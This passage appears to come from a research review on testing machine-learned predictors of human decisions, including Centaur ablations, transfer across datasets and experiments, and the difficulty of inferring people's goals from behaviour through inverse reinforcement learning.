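The order to press J is a poor test of understanding because Centaur is built to predict what people do, not to obey commands. If a transcript begins with that order and then shows the player pressing both keys, the player is probably ignoring the order, and a good predictor should keep predicting both keys. Centaur did so, but this doesn't show whether it understood the instruction.

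### Masking one thing at a time

In August 2026, Oh and Gobet ran a broader test with eight models they had trained on Centaur's data. They divided each transcript into four kinds of information: the instructions, the stimuli (what the person sees before choosing), the feedback and the earlier choices. This let them test two versions of the shortcut hypothesis. In the strong version, a model needs only the earlier choices. In the weaker version, it also uses the layout of the transcript, such as where each choice and payout appears, but not what the words and numbers mean.

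To separate the two, they wrote a version of each transcript that kept the layout but replaced the content with vague phrases. They measured what was left after each change by

retention = (guessing loss − loss after the change) / (guessing loss − loss with the full transcript)

where loss is the negative log-likelihood. A retention of 1 means that the model predicts as well as before, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing. For Centaur with choices only, the first row of the earlier table gives (3.40 − 2.62) / (3.40 − 1.82), or 0.49. The next table shows the averages for the eight models over 27 experiments.

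| Version of the transcript | How a line might look | Average retention |
|---|---|---|
| Full | You press F and get 91 points | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | You press F and get 91 points | 0.84 |
| Content of stimuli and feedback masked | You press F and get some points | −0.12 |
| Choice history only | You press F | −0.26 |

Masking the content accounts for 75.7% of the total fall. Oh and Gobet conclude that both versions of the shortcut hypothesis are wrong. Both are wrong as general claims, and some experiments show this clearly. When people chose between options described by several attributes, Centaur's loss was 0.06 with the full transcript and 0.74 with the content masked, which is slightly worse than guessing. The earlier choices were useless in that case, so Centaur must have been using the attributes.

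But the averages make the earlier choices look less useful than they are. Oh and Gobet published Centaur's loss in each experiment, so we can calculate its retention in each one. With only the choice history, Centaur's average retention is about −0.24, close to that of the smaller models, but its median is about +0.24. With the content masked, the median is about 0.5, so in a typical experiment Centaur kept about half of its advantage over guessing without information about what people had seen or won.

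The average is so low because of five experiments with retention below −1, three of which are versions of the two-step task. In one version, each round offers one of two pairs of spaceships, so the player has two options. The masked transcript mentions "spaceships" without naming the pair, which leaves the model with four possible keys. Guessing among four keys gives a loss of 1.39, but the retention formula uses 0.69, the loss from guessing between two. Centaur's loss with choices only was 1.23, which is better than guessing among the four. The negative retention comes largely from hiding which options were available, so it is weak evidence about how Centaur predicts the choice between them.

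Much of Centaur's accuracy on CPC18, the 2018 competition dataset, can come from people's earlier choices alone. Its loss was 0.35 with the full transcript and 0.41 with only the choices, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so it kept more than 80% of its advantage over guessing when the gambles were removed. People in that study chose 25 times in each problem, and someone who has just picked the same gamble ten times will probably pick it again. Centaur's good score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that it can predict how people respond to a new gamble. The competition's main track was a harder test, because entrants saw no choices from the test problems.

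Masking also creates transcripts unlike any in the models' training data. In four experiments, the models predicted better with less text. In one of these, the Iowa gambling task, where people draw from four decks of cards, average retention was 0.63 with only the instructions removed and 0.87 with the content masked as well. Oh and Gobet suggest that a model may treat "some points" as a real payout, or process the stimuli as if they belonged to another task once the instructions are gone. A drop after masking can therefore mean that the model has lost useful information, that the unfamiliar text has disrupted its predictions, or both.

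One way to avoid the confusion is to train a separate model on the masked transcripts, but this measures how well the remaining information can predict choices. Masking the input of an existing model measures how much that model depends on what was removed.

### Shuffling the earlier trials

Oh and Gobet also tested whether their models use the order of earlier trials only when it helps predict the next answer. In one experiment, 768 people saw sets of three objects and picked the odd one out. The experimenters drew each set independently and gave no feedback, so the order of earlier sets should not help predict the next answer. In the other experiment, 1,295 people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Each offer depended on the previous answer, because the procedure was designed to find the point at which the person valued the two payments equally.

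For each prediction, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials 50 times and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied. The probabilities barely changed for the odd-one-out task but did change for the payments, which suggests that the model does not rely on trial order in every task.

The evidence is limited, since there was only one experiment of each type. A model that ignored all the earlier trials would also pass the odd-one-out test. In the payments experiment, shuffling produces a sequence of offers that the procedure could never have made, so the predictions may have changed because the transcript made no sense. Although the sets of objects in the odd-one-out experiment were independent, people's answers may not have been. If someone who has just compared animals keeps thinking about animals, order matters, and a model that ignores it is missing part of how people decide.

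Together, these experiments rule out the idea that fine-tuned models generally ignore the task. They leave open how much of a model's accuracy in a given experiment comes from habits visible in the choices, and whether the people in that experiment used the same information as the model.

### Choosers with known rules

Suppose a man plays two slot machines that each pay out 90% of the time. He stays after every win and switches after every loss. A model trained without the payouts can still learn that he repeats his choice 90% of the time, which gives it a log loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A model trained with the payouts could learn his rule and reach 0. Removing the payouts therefore leaves about half of the possible advantage over guessing, even though the payouts alone determine whether he stays or switches.

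With real people, nobody knows the rule, so nobody can say how much an ablation should hurt. In September 2026, Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, avoided this problem by creating artificial choosers. In the main task, each one makes 200 choices among four slot machines whose average payouts drift up and down. The chooser updates its estimate of the machine it has just played by the learning rule from the previous section, then scores each machine by

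score = w × (estimated value − average estimate) / c + (1 − w) × s × K

Here c is a constant that scales the values, and K is 1 for the machine just played and 0 for the others. Half of the choosers tend to repeat their last choice (s = 1) and half tend to switch (s = −1). The weight w sets how much rewards matter compared with these habits. The chooser takes the machine with the highest score, except that 10% of the time it picks one of the four at random. At w = 1, choices depend only on rewards, apart from these random picks.

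For each of seven values of w, Xie trained several models on the choices of 1,000 choosers and tested them on 250 others. One was Llama 3.1 70B, Centaur's base model, which Xie fine-tuned with a method similar to Centaur's. At w = 1, it reached a loss of 0.392. A second copy, trained on the choices without the rewards, reached 0.475, while guessing among four machines gives 1.386. The second copy therefore kept more than 90% of the advantage over guessing, even though rewards had guided every choice that wasn't random. A player's past choices tend to show which machines have been paying well, so they can partly replace the payouts.

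Xie then changed the input of the models trained with rewards. Each chooser kept its own choices but received another chooser's payouts, and Xie repeated this with 20 different pairings. Swapping payouts, unlike deleting them, leaves input that the true rule can also process, so it is possible to calculate exactly how the rule's predictions should change.

At w = 1, the swap raised the true rule's loss by 2.067, from 0.356 to 2.423. The rule gives a 92.5% chance to the machine with the highest score and 2.5% to each of the others, so a loss this high means that after the swap, the machine the chooser had taken scored highest only about 35% of the time. The fine-tuned Llama's loss rose by only 0.194, which greatly understates how much the choosers relied on rewards.

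A rise in loss is a crude measure, because it depends on how confident the predictions were and errors on different choices can cancel out. Xie therefore also compared how the swap changed each machine's probability under the model and under the true rule. The response error is half the sum of the absolute differences between these changes, so it is 0 when the model's probabilities change exactly as the true rule's do. Suppose the swap lowers the true rule's probability for machine A from 92.5% to 2.5% and raises machine B's from 2.5% to 92.5%. If the model's probabilities move in the same directions by only 10 points, they are 80 points off on each machine, and the response error is 0.80.

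A simpler model did better than Llama by this measure. It had one learning rate and one parameter for how consistently choosers pick the better machine, and Xie fitted both to all the training choosers at once. Lower is better in both columns of the table.

| Model, drifting machines, w = 1 | Loss with the real rewards | Response error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.392 | 0.539 |
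| Recurrent network | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 0.463 | 0.592 |
| Simple learning model | 0.556 | 0.407 |

The simple model predicted worst but responded most like the choosers' rule. It had an advantage because it contains the same learning rule as the choosers. A psychologist who writes a simple model of real people can't assume that it contains the rule they use.

The order reversed in another task, where the choosers searched a 5-by-5 grid in which neighbouring squares gave similar rewards, and used each reward to estimate the value of the squares around it. The simple model updates only the square just chosen, so it no longer matched the true rule. At w = 1, the fine-tuned Llama had a lower loss than the simple model (1.946 compared with 2.182) and a lower response error (0.368 compared with 0.487). But the swap raised Llama's loss by 0.715, less than half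 the 1.504 increase for the true rule.

So a more accurate model may respond to an ablation more faithfully or less, depending on the task. Xie trained only one copy of Llama for each condition, so the exact figures might change with another training run. But one clear case is enough to show that an accurate model's weak response doesn't prove that people relied little on the removed information.

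An ablation can also exaggerate how much choosers relied on the information it removes. Xie tested other ways of editing the rewards on a separate group of choosers. Deleting the rewards raised the loss of the transformer trained from scratch by 0.257 even at w = 0, where rewards did not influence choices, probably because the transformer had adapted to inputs with a payout after every choice. The increase in loss depends on the type of edit even for the true rule. At w = 1, swapping the rewards raised its loss by 2.060, while replacing every reward with 50 points raised it by 1.043. The choosers relied on rewards equally in both cases, so neither number directly measures their reliance.

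### How to check an ablation

Xie recommends testing an ablation on artificial choosers before using it to draw conclusions about people. Take the horizon task, in which people explore more in longer games. A researcher might want to know whether people use the stated length of the game, and plan to find out by changing it in the transcripts given to a fine-tuned model. The check could go like this:

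1. Write rules for artificial choosers that use the length of the game to different degrees, including some that ignore it, and generate their choices.
2. Train the same kind of model on each group of choosers, with the same amount of data as the human study provides.
3. Make exactly the planned edit, for instance by swapping the stated lengths of long and short games, and give the edited transcripts to both the model and the true rule.
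4. Compare how their probabilities change. Do the same for a simple model and for a version of the true rule whose parameters have been estimated from choices, to see how much error comes from estimation alone.

If removing the length of the game barely affects the model even when it was trained on artificial choosers who depend heavily on that length, a weak effect on the model trained on people is uninformative. A strong effect is also uninformative if the removal affects the model when the artificial choosers ignore the length. If the model passes both tests, the ablation is better evidence about people, but only to the extent that they resemble the artificial choosers. Real players might use the length in a way that none of the invented rules covers.

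Even a model that responded perfectly to this check wouldn't show what happens when the information changes for a real player. Xie's swap leaves every recorded choice in place, whereas a player who received different payouts would soon start choosing differently. To learn what people rely on, researchers can change what people see. In Hong and colleagues' experiment on promotions, for example, displaying the full set of chances changed people's choices, and that evidence doesn't depend on how any model responds.

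## Does accuracy in one setting carry over to another?

Most of the scores so far come from choices that resemble the training data. The competitions tested their entries on new people and new gambles, but the organisers recruited the people in much the same way each time and drew most of the gambles from one range. A learned human model is most useful where nobody has collected data yet. The people, items or tasks there may be out of distribution, meaning they differ systematically from those in the training data.

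Suppose a model has learned from students who chose between simple gambles in a laboratory, such as a sure 3 or an 80% chance of 4. Several things could be different the next time someone uses it:

- The people, if the model has to forecast what pensioners will choose.
- The items, if the new gambles have prizes in the thousands or ten possible outcomes.
- The way of collecting data, if people answer on their phones at home.
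- The task, if people have to name a price for each gamble or learn the payoffs by trial and error.
- The rules or incentives, if people change their behaviour in response to them.

New gambles are an example of what statisticians call covariate shift, where the problems change but people would respond to any given problem as before. New people or a new way of collecting data usually bring model shift, where people respond differently to the same problems.

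### From the laboratory to the internet

The gambles in CPC15 and in choices13k, the large online dataset, come from the same range. But CPC15 participants answered in laboratories at two Israeli universities, and choices13k participants answered online for small payments. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on both. The table gives the models' squared errors on held-out problems, multiplied by 100.

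| Model | Training data | Error in the laboratory (CPC15) | Error online (choices13k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that started from BEAST | Laboratory | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| BEAST | Laboratory | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Random forest with psychological inputs | Laboratory | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Network that started from BEAST | Online | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Network that started from random weights | Online | 1.94 | 1.30 |

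The laboratory network's error was five times as large online as in the laboratory. Sampling noise in the online data accounts for some of the increase, but probably adds no more than 0.7 to the error. Networks trained on thousands of online problems also transferred poorly. They predicted laboratory choices less accurately than BEAST did, though BEAST had an advantage because its developers designed it for those experiments. Testing the networks on held-out online problems did not reveal this weakness, because the same kind of participants had answered both those problems and the training problems.

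Few gambles appear in both datasets, so Thomas and colleagues compared the laboratory network's forecasts for the choices13k gambles with those of an online network. The payoffs and probabilities alone explained 12% of the variation in the gap between the two forecasts. Adding simple summaries, such as the difference in average payoff, raised this to 49%. The forecasts differed most when one gamble was clearly better. In those cases, the online network's forecasts were closer to 50%.

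The clearest cases are problems where one gamble dominates the other, meaning that its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower and is sometimes higher. In one example, the better gamble pays $12, $14 or $96 with chances of 5%, 5% and 90%, and the other pays $12, $90 or $96 with chances of 10%, 5% and 85%. In most of these problems, 84% to 100% of laboratory participants chose the better gamble, compared with 62% to 97% of online participants.

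Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants valued gambles in much the same way and answered less carefully. They tested this by adding two kinds of noise to the laboratory network. A share of people guess, and everyone else responds less sharply to the difference between the gambles. With the values they estimated, the forecast becomes

online rate = 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × S(0.62 × L)

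where L is the logarithm of the odds that the laboratory network gives to a choice, and S turns log-odds back into a probability. A laboratory forecast of 95% becomes 76%, while one of 42% hardly moves, to 46%. This cut the error on the held-out online problems from 2.77 to 1.53, which closes 70% of the gap to the best online network in the table.

Two numbers therefore account for much of what looked like a different way of choosing. But Thomas and colleagues estimated them from choices13k itself. Someone predicting the choices of a new group wouldn't know the right amount of noise in advance, and the wrong amount can make predictions worse. The same adjustment raised the error on the laboratory choices from 0.53 to 1.43.

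The repair also doesn't show how the guessing was spread across people. Perhaps 28% of the participants guessed on every problem, or perhaps everyone guessed on 28% of problems. Records of individual choices could help distinguish the two, because a habitual guesser would pick the dominated gamble about half the time throughout the experiment. The large weight on the left and right rules in Seror's model may reflect the same inattention. A network trained only on choices13k can't separate how people value gambles from how much care they took, since both affect the choice rates in every problem it learns from.

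### New people or new gambles

Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine-learning algorithms now predict better than classic economic models on outcomes ranging from bargaining to a person's future jobs and wages. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether such an advantage carries over to a new setting. They collected data from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers. Each participant had stated the guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as a gamble with two possible outcomes.

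A model's transfer error is its error on one group after researchers have fitted it to another. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so Andrews and colleagues also calculated

normalised transfer error = transfer error / lowest error any of the models reaches when fitted to the new group

A value of 1 means that the model's error in the new setting is as low as it could have been, and a value of 2 means that the error is twice that.

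Within a single group, random forests predicted better than cumulative prospect theory (CPT) in most cases, though CPT's error was only 6% higher on average. Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs. The middle 90% of normalised transfer errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for CPT and from 1.02 to 6.42 for random forests. The best moves were equally good, but the forest's bad ones were far worse. (For a group that nobody has studied yet, each range has at least an 81% chance of containing the error, provided the new group comes from the same source as the other 44.)

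A further test counts against the explanation that a flexible algorithm learns the quirks of one group of people. One of the 14 papers covers 30 countries. Participants in 29 of them valued the same 27 gambles, and those in the other country valued 23 of the 27. When Andrews and colleagues used only these data, so that the people changed but the gambles hardly did, the ranges of transfer error for the forest and for CPT were indistinguishable. When they normalised the errors, they found a small difference.

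They use an invented example to show why the gambles matter. Suppose the training data contain one gamble, an even chance of 10 or nothing, which people value at 3. Expected utility with the function x^a fits this exactly when a is about 0.58. A decision tree also fits it exactly, by predicting 3 for every gamble. If the next group values the same gamble at 4, both models miss by 1. But suppose the next group instead values a gamble with a 10% chance of 20 and a 90% chance of 10, and values it at 11. Expected utility predicts just under 11, while the tree still predicts 3, even though the worst possible outcome is 10.

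The real failures seem to have been of this sort. Andrews and colleagues could predict much of the variation in how badly the forest did relative to CPT from the gambles alone, without data on how people valued them. The best single predictor was whether every training gamble had the same pair of prizes, as was the case in three groups. The forest's predicted error was 5.5 times CPT's when it had trained on one of those groups, and 1.4 times otherwise. The three groups supplied the training data for 7% of the pairs, so the forest's worst 5% of results could come largely from them. Training on three groups at a time also narrowed the gap between the forest and CPT.

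These results fit the comparison of laboratory and online choices, where the gambles came from the same range but the people and the setting changed. BEAST's error rose almost to the level of the network's. Building a theory into the model helped when the problems were new, but it helped little when people responded differently to the same kind of problem.

BEAST-GB, the hybrid that won CPC18, may do better at predicting choices in new settings. Plonsky and colleagues report that it generalised robustly to experimental contexts it had not seen, and that it outperformed direct empirical generalisation, which uses the choices observed in one context to predict those in another. A model can do this without any information about how the contexts differ, because choice rates from small samples are noisy. Suppose that 60% of people in one context would choose a gamble, compared with 56% in another.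 If a forecaster has observed only 16 people in the first context, and they disagree about as much as people did in CPC18, the expected squared error of using their choice rate to predict the second is 0.04² for the difference between contexts plus about 0.007 for sampling, or 0.0086. A model that has learned the true 60% from many similar problems, and predicts 60% for the second context too, has a squared error of only 0.0016. The result is therefore good evidence that BEAST-GB averages out noise and captures what the contexts share, but weaker evidence that it can predict what changes between them.

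### New experiments

For models like Centaur, the new setting is often a different experiment. Binz and colleagues tested a few such changes, but Oh and Gobet compared many models on a larger set. They fine-tuned 14 language models on Psych-101, Centaur's training data, and focused on eight with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The eight models' average log-likelihood scores differed by at most 0.028 on new participants in familiar experiments. The scores differed by up to 0.244 on 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101, ranging from about 0.79 for the best model to 1.03 for the worst.

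The difference came from model size. The next table shows how much the score improves when the model is ten times larger, for two families of language models, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3 after fine-tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 before fine-tuning | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3 after fine-tuning | 0.026 | 0.172 |

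For Qwen3, model size matters about twice as much on the new experiments as on the training experiments before fine-tuning, and about seven times as much after. If this were only because the new experiments had a wider scale, for instance because people had more answers to choose from, the factor would be similar before and after. Fine-tuning let the small models catch up on the experiments they were trained on, but most of that gain did not carry over to others.

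All 14 fine-tuned models beat the best ordinary language model on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. This comparison puts the smaller fine-tuned models at a disadvantage, because the ordinary model had 14 billion parameters. Still, a researcher with a new kind of experiment may get better predictions from a large language model that wasn't trained on Psych-101 than from a small one fine-tuned on its ten million human choices.

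More participants would probably not solve the problem. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the training data, the improvement for the largest model shrank from 0.016 to 0.008 per doubling. Every subset included all 160 experiments, so they could not measure the effect of a wider range of experiments, which seems more likely to help. They also warn that a noise ceiling estimated with one of these models is trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in its training data. A psychologist who used the ceiling for other kinds might wrongly conclude that a theory had explained all the predictable behaviour, because the model had failed to predict some of it.

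Simpler models also have trouble with new tasks. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* describes a study in which children and adults each played several learning games. In one, players learned which of two flowers each butterfly preferred, and the preferences never changed, so a good player can give every past reward similar weight. In the slot machine game whose odds swap halfway, the same player should rely mostly on recent rewards. The learning rule from the earlier sections could describe the player in both games, with a learning rate of 0.1 in the butterfly game and 0.5 in the slot machine game. A researcher who carried the rate from one game to the other would predict badly and might wrongly reject the rule.

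### Outcomes beyond the training range

A model may also have to predict behaviour more extreme than any in its training data. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, studied this problem in a common method. Researchers use a language model to turn the text of each question into a list of several hundred numbers, then fit a regression that predicts people's answers from those numbers. In an earlier study, this method's predictions from descriptions of diseases correlated at 0.725 with how severe people judged the diseases to be.

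Researchers usually test such a regression on randomly held-out texts. Most of these have close neighbours in the training data, so the regression can interpolate, or estimate a value between known ones. Schlegelmilch and Dome use an imaginary sleep experiment to illustrate how this differs from predicting beyond the range of the training data. In it, people score 90% on a test after a normal night, 75% after moderate sleep loss and 60% after severe loss. If a researcher holds out the moderate group, a model that predicts similar scores for similar descriptions will predict about 75%, halfway between the other two groups. If the researcher holds out the severe group, the model will again predict about 75%, because the moderate group is the closest match. A straight line through the first two groups would predict 60%.

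Across several real datasets, Schlegelmilch and Dome found that these regressions could be badly wrong outside the training range and sometimes reversed a true relationship. They suggest this could happen with the diseases if a health service told its staff to describe serious illnesses in mild language. Mild wording would then predict high severity in those texts, and the same regression could rank the diseases backwards when applied to other writers' descriptions.

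Experiments seldom cover the extremes, partly for ethical reasons, so this weakness is easy to miss. For example, the network trained on choices13k never predicted choice rates near 0% or 100%, which laboratory participants often produce when one gamble dominates the other. Centaur-style models may have the same weakness, and Oh and Gobet note that nobody has yet tested them on outcomes more extreme than those in Psych-101.

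Schlegelmilch and Dome propose training a model several times on different parts of the data and checking how much its predictions for the same cases change. Large changes are a good warning, but stable predictions can also be wrong. A simple theory can also fail when it extrapolates. The straight line loses 15 points with each step of sleep loss, so at the seventh step it predicts a score below zero. A researcher needs some reason to think that the decline keeps the same shape before trusting the line beyond the data.

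### When people adapt to a new rule

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated from past data can stop holding as soon as a government tries to exploit it, a problem now known as the Lucas critique. Economists had used such relationships, like the one between inflation and unemployment, to forecast the effects of new policies. But the relationships depended on what people expected, and a new policy changes what people expect.

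Suppose a household drinks one packet of coffee a week, and its local shop cuts the price every fourth week. The household buys four packets in each cheap week and none in between. A model that predicts four packets at the low price and none at the full price will be right every time, including in weeks that a researcher holds out for testing. If the shop then makes the low price permanent, the model will predict four packets a week, but the household will buy only one because it no longer has a reason to stock up.

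A model in which the household buys enough to last until the next cheap week would predict both cases correctly. It is no more complicated than the first model, but it includes the reason the household bought four packets. The household may still be following a different rule, such as filling a shelf that holds four packets whenever coffee is cheap. Under the permanent low price, that rule also leads to one packet a week. If the shop instead cut the price every eighth week, the planning rule would predict eight packets and the shelf rule four. How much of the decision process a model has to get right therefore depends on which change it has to predict.

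Economists make forecasts of this kind. Andrews and colleagues mention that in 1974 Daniel McFadden predicted demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's new rapid transit system. For their own ranges, they assume that the old and new settings come from a common source, but they acknowledge that the periods before and after a policy seldom do. The method would still work with a collection of past policies, each with data from before and after the change. The track record would then consist of forecasts of how people respond to new rules, which is what someone planning another policy needs to know.

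### Is a truer process what makes a model transfer?

The case for modelling the decision process depends on a mechanism continuing to work when its surroundings change. Lecture slides from the Gershman Lab, a computational neuroscience group, give the example of a cow, which will appear in a photograph whether it stands in a field or on a beach. A system that has learned such causes will generalise to new backgrounds, while one that relies on accidental correlations will not. By this argument, a model that predicts well in new settings has probably captured something about how people decide.

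CPT is an awkward case for the argument because it transferred well between groups, even though people's eye movements and decision times don't look like those of someone who multiplies values by weights. The test suited CPT, since every gamble had two outcomes. Agassi and Plonsky point out that it did much worse than BEAST on the more varied problems of the choice prediction competitions. Still, CPT transferred more reliably than a random forest, and this need not be because it captures how people decide.

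One possible explanation is CPT's restrictive structure. Once a researcher has estimated CPT's parameters from some gambles, those parameters determine its predictions for every other gamble. CPT also requires that a gamble's value lie between its two prizes and never fall when the larger prize rises. Its low restrictiveness showed that it is still fairly flexible on two-outcome gambles, but a decision tree has no built-in link between one gamble and another.

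Such a link can come from arithmetic alone. The tree learned from an even chance of 10 or nothing, which people valued at 3. Instead of the amount, it could predict the fraction of the distance from the lower prize to the higher one, which is 0.3 here. For the gamble between 20 and 10, it would then predict 13. People said 11, so the error would fall from 8 to 2, though the change adds no psychological theory. Requiring the prediction to rise with the chance of the larger prize might improve it further.

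Theories that are wrong in some respects can supply useful structure too. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* reports a network for pricing financial options that trained first on data simulated from an economic theory and then on real prices. The network substantially outperformed both the theory and models that learned only from data, and the method does not require all the theory's restrictions to be correct. Starting from BEAST's forecasts likewise reduced the online network's error on laboratory choices from 1.94 to 1.38, but this is weaker evidence because the network may have learned facts about the laboratory from BEAST. Oh and Gobet's results suggest that transfer can also come from knowledge of the situations that experiments describe. A language model with 14 billion parameters has probably learned more about those situations than one with 0.6 billion, though there is no more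 reason to think it follows human mental steps.

To separate structure from process, researchers could build a control for each theory that rules out the same patterns of choice but uses formulas nobody proposes as a description of thinking, like the rescaled tree. If CPT transferred no better than these controls, its structure would be enough to explain its success. If it kept beating them on new gambles, the particular shapes of its value and weighting functions would matter, though a different process could still produce those shapes.

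A sharper test would manipulate one proposed process while keeping the payoffs and probabilities the same. CPT with fixed parameters makes the same forecast however the gambles appear on the screen, whereas an attention-based model predicts that choices will shift when the screen draws people's eyes to the risky option. Le Pelley and Newell found this kind of shift when they steered people's gaze. The direction of the shift is weak evidence on its own, since many theories could explain it after the fact. The evidence would be stronger if an attention model fitted to ordinary choices predicted the size of the shift in advance, and did so more accurately than equally restrictive models.

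Artificial choosers allow a cleaner comparison because the researcher knows their rule and can vary how accurately a model describes it separately from how restrictive the model is. Xie's experiments with swapped rewards already come close to this. The simple learning model responded more like the choosers than the fine-tuned Llama did, but only in the task where it contained their learning rule. It had the same two parameters in both tasks, so its simplicity can't explain the difference. Having the right rule mattered for these choosers and this kind of change.

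## What goes wrong when an AI system relies on a predictive model of people?

A model that predicts people's choices accurately can fail in each of its three main uses in AI, for different reasons. First, an assistant may infer what someone wants from what they choose, so that it can act on their behalf. Second, developers of language models collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict the ratings, and then favour answers that the reward model scores highly. Third, researchers and companies put questions to simulated participants when asking real people would be slow or expensive.

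### The same choices, opposite goals

Computer scientists call working backwards from behaviour to a goal inverse reinforcement learning. They write the goal as a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a planner p, which covers all of a person's reasoning and biases and turns the goal into behaviour:

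π = p(R)

Here π is the person's policy, a list of what they would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so there is nothing left to predict. Even then, many combinations of planner and goal produce the same policy. For the woman who always takes a sure 3 over an 80% chance of 4, the table adds two combinations to the two explanations given earlier.

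| How she plans | What she wants | What an assistant with that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates correctly | Money, with each extra unit worth less to her | Take the sure 3 |
| Treats 80% as 61% | As much money as possible on average | Take the gamble |
| Picks whatever serves her goal worst | As little money as possible | Refuse both |
| Follows fixed habits, whatever her goal | Nothing | Anything |

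The third row is an example of a general trick. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each goal as p would treat its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so someone who maximises a goal behaves exactly like someone who minimises its opposite. No further choices could separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt an earlier theorem to show how much is at stake. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever the assistant does, some goal that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half as large as the worst loss possible.

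Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the third and fourth rows, even though they look absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the goal. Reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so this measure hardly distinguishes a goal from its opposite. The explanation in the fourth row is also short, because it needs little more than a program for the behaviour itself.

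They also argue that the explanation people would endorse is longer than these, because it has to specify the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part as a conjecture, and it is weaker than the rest of their argument. A complicated explanation of behaviour can still be the shortest one, because the behaviour is complicated too. If human brains contain something like goals and planning, the shortest program for what people do might have to include them.

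That objection doesn't remove the minus signs. Physicists could also write their laws with two minus signs that cancel out, and it wouldn't matter, because they use the laws as a whole to make predictions. But an assistant separates the goal from the planner so that it can pursue the goal more competently than the person does. Once it discards the planner, nothing cancels a minus sign in the goal, so the assistant does the opposite of what the person wants.

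Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when others have made mistakes. Their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Assuming that people usually act in their own interests would rule out the third row. To choose between the first two rows, an assistant could show the woman how often the gamble pays and give more weight to what she chooses afterwards. This adds evidence, but it also assumes that her informed choices reflect her wishes better than her earlier ones did. Her eye movements could help show that she misjudged the probability, but they couldn't establish that assumption either.

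### A slightly wrong model of people's mistakes

Most methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the better an action serves their goal, the more likely they are to take it. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this assumption is safe even though it is false. A system that assumes noisy rationality can still find the best course of action for anyone who is always most likely to take the best action and occasionally takes each of the others, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. A system that assumes people never make mistakes has no such guarantee if they depart from that assumption at all.

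A bias is more harmful than random slips when it makes the wrong action the most likely one. Suppose a person heads for a small reward nearby because they haven't looked far enough ahead to see a larger one. A system that assumes people choose rationally apart from random slips will infer that they value the two about equally. In the simulations in Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of irrationality impaired the inferences far more than the irrationality itself did.

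A system could instead learn people's biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried this with five simulated biases in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Learning them worked better overall than assuming that people are either perfectly or noisily rational, but it was difficult without some prior knowledge of the people being modelled.

No model of human mistakes will be perfect, so it matters how much errors in the model distort the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic result is that, for any set of observed actions from a continuous range, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and the inferred goal can still be badly wrong. Their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly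 the actions the system observed, which they consider unlikely in practice.

The optimistic result puts a limit on the error:

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the extra log-likelihood loss per choice from using the model's probabilities instead of the person's true ones, given the person's true goal. The constant c measures how strongly the observed behaviour is evidence against other goals. Suppose the goal is a number between 0 and 1 and the model's extra loss is 0.02 per choice. If c is 1, the squared error in the inferred goal is at most 0.04 on average, so the inferred goal is typically within 0.2 of the truth. If c is 0.01, the limit is 4, which is no help, since the squared error can't exceed 1. Better predictions therefore guarantee a better estimate of the goal only if different goals lead to clearly different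 behaviour.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also tested this on Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft to a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's position from the steering. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed skilled play could put the pad in the wrong place. As the researchers gradually replaced a model of a near-perfect player with one that imitated these people, the inferred position steadily improved. But they knew where the pad was when they built the imitation, and nobody has a comparable record of what people want from their careers or savings.

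Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two goals on a scale from 0, when the goals rank all courses of action the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that if a system is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, the goal it infers is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one.

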